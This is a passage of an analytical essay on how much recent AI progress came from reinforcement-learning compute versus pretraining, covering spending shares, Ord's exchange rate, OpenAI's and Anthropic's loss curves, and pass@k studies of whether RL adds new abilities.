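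A tenfold increase every four months would be a thousandfold increase in a year. Khatri and colleagues note that xAI took a similar step between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. xAI was probably unusual. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, had written that AI companies generally spent little on RL compared with pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equality but were probably close.

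### Why estimates for R1 differ fivefold

How much further RL compute could grow after o3 depends on how large these RL stages were in absolute terms. Outsiders have used DeepSeek's R1 as a guide, but the published figures disagree. Epoch AI estimated R1's RL compute at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs), or 20% of the compute used to pretrain V3. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero.

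The lower figure comes from DeepSeek's own accounts. R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours, while V3's pretraining took 2.664 million, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Including the rest of the work behind R1 brings the total cost to $294,000. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, that is 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining.

The higher figure dates from before DeepSeek published those costs and is based on the assumption that R1's training generated about 2 trillion tokens. That token count now looks far too high, because it would mean an average of almost 380,000 tokens for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, and the length limit for most of the run was 32,768 tokens.

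The units also differ, which makes the real disagreement larger. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating text one token at a time, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips use 5–20% of that capacity in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, RL that takes 5.5% of the chip time does less than 3% of the arithmetic.

Estimates of o3's RL compute depend heavily on which figure is used for R1. If o1 used as much as Epoch AI estimates for R1, then o3 used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the compute of a pretraining run of roughly the size Ord assumes (10²⁵ FLOP). If o1's RL compute was closer to the figure DeepSeek disclosed, o3 used less than a tenth of such a run, and OpenAI could easily have increased it tenfold again. But o1 was probably a larger model than R1, so o3's RL compute may lie between these two estimates.

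### What developers have disclosed since

DeepSeek's models show the catch-up in spending within one company. The original V3 used 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, or 0.2% of its pretraining, although it also learned from the outputs of R1's predecessors. Training R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. Eleven months after R1, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. In line with the underfunding hypothesis, it also named too little spending on post-training as one of three reasons why open models had fallen behind closed ones.

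*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model of October 2026 and $0.9 million for a smaller one. For the larger model, generating rollouts and updating the model each took about 44% of the RL cost, and grading took the other 13%. Based on parameter and token counts, pretraining the larger model took about 2.3 times as much compute as pretraining V3. At V3's cost per unit of compute, that would be about $12 million, so RL cost roughly a fifth as much as pretraining. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about an eighth.

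Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone much further. For Composer 1.5, it scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model as before, and Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and *Model Drop* (2026) both report that about 85% of the model's total compute went into training that Cursor added. This training included some further pretraining on code as well as RL.

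| Model | Date | Share of pretraining | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | All post-training, by chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | RL and fine-tuning, by chip time |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100% | RL, from a launch chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | All post-training, by cost |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% | All post-training, by compute |
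| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% | All training Cursor added, by compute |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 20% | RL, by estimated cost |

Cursor is a special case because someone else had already paid for the pretraining, so almost all of its own spending had to go to later stages. A low RL share also does not prove that a developer neglected RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 with an RL stage that used under 1% of its pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well with under 0.01%. As Epoch AI points out, both had first been trained on reasoning chains written by other companies' models, so they got much of the benefit of RL without using the compute themselves.

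### Why catching up happens only once

A simple formula shows how catch-up scaling helps and why it ends. Let P be spending on pretraining and Q spending on RL, and suppose that

capability = a ln P + b ln Q

where a and b are the weights of the two stages. Each tenfold increase in either input then adds a fixed amount. An extra dollar adds a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/Q if it goes to RL. When Q is tiny, b/Q is enormous, so moving money to RL pays. It stops paying when a/P = b/Q. If the whole budget is B = P + Q, this happens when

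Q/B = b/(a + b)

The best share does not depend on the size of the budget. Once a developer reaches it, both inputs can grow only as fast as the budget does.

In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best RL share was between 20% and 28%. A share of 25% means that the weight a is three times the weight b. In that case, raising RL from 1% of the budget to 25% adds as much capability as multiplying the whole budget by 1.8. Starting from 0.01%, it adds as much as multiplying the budget by 5.7. If budgets grow fourfold a year, the first increase equals five months of normal budget growth and the second equals fifteen.

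A developer who makes that move quickly will see a burst of progress. While RL compute grows tenfold every four months and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, capability in this example rises about twice as fast as it does once both grow fourfold a year. Some of the benefit is permanent, because with both inputs growing, each doubling of the budget adds a third more capability than doubling pretraining alone would.

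Real training does not follow the formula exactly. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, Shen and colleagues found that the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified network in which the best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, with pretraining always taking the largest share. The best share also depends on the developer's goal. When Shen and colleagues gave a model 16 attempts at each puzzle and counted any success, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL. In all of these cases, though, there is a best share, and a developer can close the gap to it only once.

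### The price of the next tenfold increase

If RL costs a fraction q of what pretraining costs, increasing RL spending tenfold multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10q) ÷ (1 + q).

| RL cost before, as a share of pretraining | Total training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 5.5% | 1.47 |
| 10% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5.5 |

Under the formula, every row gives the same gain because Q grows tenfold in each. If pretraining has three times the weight of RL, the increase in the first row adds nearly seven times as much capability as splitting the same extra money between the two stages in their existing proportions. In the last row, the increase adds only a third as much as the proportional split. Cursor's next move fits this pattern. The company put most of Composer 2.5's compute into later training and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI,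 using ten times the total compute, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

Budgets are growing fast enough that developers can still afford large increases, but less often than before. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's growth at threefold. These totals include the cost of serving users, but if training budgets grow at the same rates, a 5.5-fold increase would take Anthropic about fifteen months and OpenAI about nineteen, compared with four months for the step from o1 to o3.

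### Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking

Ord compared the effects of RL compute and inference compute using OpenAI's two o1 graphs, which both show AIME scores over a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The same gain therefore takes roughly twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

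The o3 graph is roughly consistent with this. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%. By Ord's rule, ten times the RL compute should improve scores about as much as three times the thinking, and o3 does match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise matches o3's scores with about a third of the tokens on a coding benchmark and on GPQA Diamond.

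Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that a thousandfold increase in inference has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the size of the step from one GPT generation to the next, would then take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by November 2025, while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by roughly a million. He therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before RL scaling stopped being cheap.

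On these figures, six tenfold increases in RL produce the same gain as two in pretraining, so pretraining has three times the weight of RL. The chess experiments gave the same ratio. Even on Ord's pessimistic view of RL, then, spending a quarter of the training budget on it is justified.

### How far to trust the exchange rate

The most serious problem with Ord's estimate, raised by Epoch AI in reply, is that the data on RL scaling is thin. Both training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest. The o1 graphs, read literally, also give a smaller number than his. If a hundredfold increase in RL compute adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes about a 4,300-fold increase. The GPT-5 comparison adds little, because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred a tenfold increase from the same result. His extension of the estimate to pretraining is weaker still, because any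 error in the RL slope compounds with the error in a conversion rate taken partly from board games.

The shallow slope may also come from rollouts getting longer. R1-Zero's rollouts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of the step count would then rise half as steeply against the logarithm of compute. That could explain the whole difference between the two o1 graphs. Developers can try to limit the growth in length. Xiaomi's graders, for example, favour shorter solutions, although *MiMo-V2.6* shows that token use still generally rose during training.

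Better algorithms also raise the score that a given amount of compute can reach. Together, the refinements that open developers published between January and September 2025 probably made training three to eight times faster. At the slope of the o3 graph, that speedup is equivalent to 7 to 14 points on the AIME with no increase in RL compute. Ord's exchange rate between RL compute and scores describes one method at one time, so a developer who keeps improving the method needs less compute for each gain than that rate implies.

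Finally, the exchange rate compares multiples, so the dollar costs depend on how much a company already spends on RL and on serving users. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training, half of it on RL, and $3 billion on serving users. Using ten times as much RL would add $4.5 billion to its costs, while tripling the length of every answer, which has the same effect by Ord's rule, would add $6 billion. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so they may find it worth scaling RL well past the point where it stops being cheap.

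### Dividing the gain between ideas and spending

The o3 graph comes closest to showing how much more RL compute helps when the method stays the same. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems. The earliest o1 on the graph solved about 26% with a ten-thousandth of o3's RL compute, a gain of about 14 points. The other 62 points, about four-fifths of the total gain, came as RL compute grew. o3's scores also roughly continue o1's line, which suggests that changes to the method between the two models added little on this test. The comparison is crude because OpenAI may have used different versions of the AIME for GPT-4o and o3, and many of the 62 points depend on the longer answers that trained models write.

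Comparisons at equal compute measure the contribution of ideas, and they put the speed-up from better algorithms at threefold to eightfold. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and perhaps tenfold again for GPT-5. On these figures, ideas account for between a fifth and almost half of the growth in effective RL compute (actual compute multiplied by the speed-up), measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate combines open developers' algorithms with OpenAI's spending, and OpenAI may have had some of the same improvements from the start.

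By both methods, spending accounts for more than half of the gain, but only within reinforcement learning on mathematics. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, most of Xiaomi's gain came before it spent the $2.6 million on its main RL run. The previous MiMo model scored 19.0%, while the new one scored 58.4% when the run began and 72.6% when it ended. The 39 points gained before the run came from changes that included an added stage of training on examples of AI agents at work. If models trained with RL produced those examples, some of that earlier gain is also indirectly due to RL.

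Evidence from the leading companies is harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training and RL compute. If that is right, better pretraining was not a cause, but the gains could still have come from new post-training ideas as well as more spending. Anthropic's disclosures suggest a larger role for ideas. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and that Anthropic credits algorithmic progress along with reinforcement learning. At V3's price per FLOP, 10²⁶ FLOP costs a little under $200 million. Unless RL cost far more per operation, most of these models cannot have had the billion-dollar RL stages that Amodei thought companies were working towards.

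Some of the gain cannot be divided between spending and ideas, because they worked only in combination. Cursor found that Composer began to solve most of its training problems during RL, at which point more compute on the same problems would have taught it little. For Composer 2.5, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, made them harder as training went on, and added a new way of telling the model which step in a long rollout had gone wrong. It also changed the amount of training, so its results cannot show how much any one change contributed. In work on Composer 2, Cursor also found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

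Finding new ideas also takes compute. Khatri and colleagues used about four times as many GPU-hours to compare training recipes as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. That compute counts as spending, but it mainly produced a better method.

A company with enough chips could measure the split more directly by training the same pretrained model four times, with the 2024 and 2026 recipes each run at 2024 and 2026 levels of RL compute. The share credited to compute would still depend on whether compute or the recipe was changed first. If the old recipe breaks down in long runs, as Khatri and colleagues' basic version of GRPO did after 3,500 GPU-hours, extra compute improves results very little when added before the new recipe and a great deal when added after it.

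## How much of recent progress came from pretraining instead?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved by the company's own measure, so nearly all of its progress in those years came from later stages of training and from longer thinking. Since early 2026 its pretraining has improved quickly, so reasoning training no longer accounts for all of the company's progress. Outsiders learned this on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

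### What log-perplexity measures

A model's log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the log-perplexity is 1.03. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

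OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That drop in loss means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

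Pachocki cares about this number because a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and he thinks most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. The number is useful here because developers measure it before post-training, so reinforcement learning on the same model cannot affect it.

### Three flat years and a steep fall

Loss changed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13-model series and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The second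 rate is 7.1 times the first, even though they left out an unreleased internal model.

Extra compute alone is unlikely to explain this. Under the usual power law, described in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI did not plot its losses against training compute, but GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much extra compute helps. Its loss was 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. If it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, that tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.028. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 would take more than five tenfold increases in a single year. Even if each lowered the loss by twice as much, it would take nearly three. So either OpenAI's data and methods improved a great deal, or something is wrong with the measurement.

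The factor of seven also depends on which earlier period the new rate is compared with. If GPT-3.5 is dated to ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022, the loss fell by 0.086 in the year and a half between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, or about 0.06 a year. The rate since February is less than three times that. A straight line through those two models reaches 0.76 in autumn 2026, roughly when OpenAI reached it. On this view, OpenAI fell behind its earlier pace for two years and then caught up. The line is weak evidence of a steady trend, because GPT-4 had already come close to GPT-4o's loss fourteen months earlier, but it is a reason not to expect the loss to keep falling at 0.156 a year for another year.

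The steep part of the series also has too few base models to tell whether the loss is now falling steadily or whether OpenAI made two or three large jumps, one with each new base model. Extrapolating would be justified only if the loss is falling steadily.

### What a test on OpenAI's own code can show

Private code is a useful test because models cannot have memorised it from the internet, as they can with public benchmarks, and using the same sample each time makes a company's models comparable. But it is only one kind of text. AI developers have put more effort into code as coding agents have become important, and a model pretrained on more code will predict code better even if it has not improved on chemistry or law. Newer models may also have been trained on more of the public software libraries that OpenAI's programmers use.

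Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, though it notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. A small sample is more of a problem for applying the results to other text than for comparing models, because a passage that happens to be hard is hard for all of them.

Another possible fault is that the series may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more to predict, so the loss per token rises by about 0.05 even though the model is no worse. The old trend took two years to lower the loss by that much. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look longer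 than it was. It would explain the fall in loss in 2026 only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov measured open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's whole curve reflects a shift towards code. It does not rule this out, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more abruptly than the open-weight developers did.

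### The same loss, very different models

Pachocki published the series as part of a proposal that AI developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shared Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss is not enough, partly because it doesn't capture anything models gain from reinforcement learning.

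His best evidence is a comparison of GPT-4o with o3, which Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and others have since repeated. It combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's own capability index, which are close to Epoch AI's ECI scores for the same models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
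|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, o3's loss advantage of 0.002 would account for less than one of the 22 points it gained. So even if OpenAI built o3 on a better base model than GPT-4o, the better model helped little by this measure. OpenAI could still have trained o3's base model on extra mathematics and science, which would hardly show up in a test on code.

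Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all had about the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. This makes Ord's comparison of 3.5 and 3.7 more convincing, since that comparison depended on the base model having changed little. It also shows that post-training is more than reasoning training, because the first 3 points came before Anthropic had released a reasoning model.

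Kaplan's figures depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's index, and he was arguing against a limit that would also apply to his own company. But the main comparison uses a competitor's losses, and Epoch AI's independent scores are also much higher for o3 than for GPT-4.5. A bias in the index is unlikely to have created a 22-point gap between models with the same loss.

### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

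Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when pretraining stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a simple equation:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is measured on each model's base model and adjusted for differences in tokenizer. The coefficient of interest, c, is the expected difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models predict text equally well. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year in the reasoning era, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

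The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the result barely changes with the kind of text used to measure loss. But there are several problems with concluding that post-training and pretraining each produced half of the progress.

The release date captures everything other than loss that improved over time, which includes reasoning training but also conventional fine-tuning, longer thinking and any leakage of benchmark questions into training data. Loss is also an imperfect measure of base model quality. A regression underestimates the effect of a poorly measured variable, and because newer base models tend to be better, some of that effect would be attributed to the release date instead, making 52% too high. On the other hand, the sample contains only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump from models like V3 to models like R1.

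The equation also adds the two effects, but in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better pretraining made reinforcement learning more productive. Part of the progress may therefore come from the interaction between the two stages.

Ivanov is unsure whether his result carries over to closed models. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their improvement at a fixed loss comes from those models. The leading companies have to find their own improvements, but they can also spend far more on RL. The closed models in Kaplan's post improved faster at a fixed loss than Ivanov's did. The rate was about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and about 15 from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. But both periods include the initial jump, so these rates are a poor guide to what reasoning training added later. Post-training most likely produced almost all of the gains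 at OpenAI up to 2025, and its share has probably fallen since.

### Why pretraining sped up again

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI simply fixed its two-year failure to scale up pretraining. In gw's view, this let the company apply two years of accumulated research at once and use its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw criticises METR's analysis for leaving out this explanation.

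gw's explanation fits the evidence well. The steep fall began around the time of Spud and brought OpenAI roughly back to the line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall only recovered a level OpenAI had already reached in February 2025 with a large and expensive model. If gw is right, pretraining also went through a kind of catch-up scaling in 2026, and it should improve more slowly once the backlog is gone.

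Anthropic's curve is a reason for some doubt, because its loss also fell sharply late in 2026 and a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain that. Companies measure loss on different code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the drop came with an unreleased model from November, which also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. But this is a single model, and Anthropic may have had its own backlog or just trained something larger.

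Pretraining may also have helped Anthropic earlier in the year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capability scores and found that they fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That model began a new family above Anthropic's earlier Opus models. METR had estimated a speed-up of about two, without a jump. nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training late could explain the faster progress, but a jump with a new model family looks more like the effect of a better base model. Several such trend lines fit the data about equally well.

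Better training data is another likely cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is a little under a doubling each year. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han think that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from worse text. They also point out that much research on model design has made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at equal compute does not measure.

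### Did reasoning models help?

If reasoning models helped improve pretraining, which they could have done by writing training data, some of the gain since February is an indirect return on reasoning training. A reasoning model can produce millions of worked solutions and programs, automatic checks can discard those that fail, and the next base model can learn from the rest. This would work especially well for code, which is what OpenAI's test measures. There is no public evidence of how much it contributed. Patel and Han say that the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can extend a collection of human text without making models worse.

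Reasoning models could also have helped with the research. Researchers improve a dataset largely by training small models on different versions and keeping the best version, and Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could do this. However, the timing is evidence against a large role at the start of the fall. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI must have settled the design of a model released in March 2026 during 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. dprkay likewise expects better algorithms to show up later in pretraining than in post-training, and guesses the difference is three to six months. AI help is a more plausible cause of the improvements in the autumn. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with help from AI, as early as 2027.

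### What faster pretraining could hide

The fall in loss has not yet produced a matching rise in measured capability. At GPT-4.5's rate of 10 ECI points for each 0.028 fall in loss, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Record ECI scores rose by only about 14 points a year up to August 2026. Either lower loss on OpenAI's code raises capability much less than this simple conversion implies, or the benefits had not yet reached released models.

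Record scores also rose no faster in the ten months after GPT-5 than in the eleven months before it. If pretraining contributed more in the later period and the total stayed the same, reasoning training must have contributed less, and its returns could have begun to shrink without slowing the overall trend. This is only a possibility so far, because Anthropic set most of the records in 2026 while the steep fall in loss was OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's series ended before GPT-6 Astra came out. Testing it would require the loss, capability score and RL compute of each OpenAI model released since February.

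## Does the training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reasoning training rewards only solutions that the model has written itself. Many researchers therefore suspect that it adds no new abilities and only makes a base model's rare successes common. If so, pretraining limits what reasoning training can achieve. Gains would slow as the model learned to do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally, and would pick up again when the developer pretrained a better base model. If training can also add abilities, one base model could keep improving for much longer.

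*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives the first view a theoretical basis. It defines coverage as the probability a model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage, so a model with lower loss is not necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

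Researchers test the question by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first and unable to solve the second.

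| Model | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Most users want one good answer, so they would prefer the trained model, although it solves fewer problems than the base model when both are given many attempts. Training can easily cause this loss. A group of eight rollouts on a problem like the second contains a success only 15% of the time, so training rarely reinforces the method that works there. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep pushing the model towards other methods.

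### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

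They also followed one training run step by step. The run used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, and they tested the model on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

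On the 2024 AIME, a similar trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, while the starting model solved four that the trained model missed.

Even if the base model sets the limit, the trained model was far from reaching it. Its pass@1 was 28%, while the base model's pass@256 was 69%. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and with all of them pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better algorithms could therefore keep raising pass@1 for some time without adding any ability. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts they tested, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

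Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting up the pass@1 gains of 20 released models, all trained from models that already wrote long chains of thought. The gains came from finishing within the token limit, from being right more often after finishing, and from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. These newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics tests. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of these wins. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem, so this method should, if anything, overstate the abilities that training adds.

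### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Guessing may explain some of the base models' success. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version that DAPO's developers trained, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution three times.

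Under the stricter grading, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier mathematics tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. One AIME problem, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, shows why the stricter grading matters. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place, and still got the correct answer, 480.

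Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose 30% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41, so the average advantage before scaling is +0.49 for sound chains and −0.21 for flawed ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although it also rewards flawed chains that happen to reach the right answer. When they repeated DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

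Guessing probably does not fully explain why base models catch up. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand and found that the base model had produced valid reasoning for five of six very hard AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The sample is small, but human readers are probably more reliable than an 8-billion-parameter model at judging reasoning. Base models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

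### When coverage grows

Short training on a single subject may also make reinforcement learning look more limited than it is. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model beat the starting model on many tasks even when both had many attempts, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed every time. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weak, and shrank on some tasks where it was already strong. ProRL used more varied tasks than most earlier studies, so longer training alone may not explain the difference. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics at the 8,000-token limit used in its training, and found that the entire gain came from finishing answers within that limit.

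Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after training it on mathematics alone.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20% → 26% | 63% → 64% |
| MATH-500 | 73% → 87% | 98% → 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |

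The BoxNet result is the strongest evidence here of wider coverage. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training raised BoxNet's pass@1024 further, to 67%. A Gemma model trained on the same mathematics also improved, from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell.

The AIME changes are much less certain because each comes from two problems. On the 2024 test, the base model had solved one of the two lost problems in only three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. Wen and colleagues show another Qwen model getting the right answer to what appears to be the second problem, about colourings of an octagon, through faulty reasoning, so the base model's one success may have been luck. A model with no successes in 1,024 attempts could also have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

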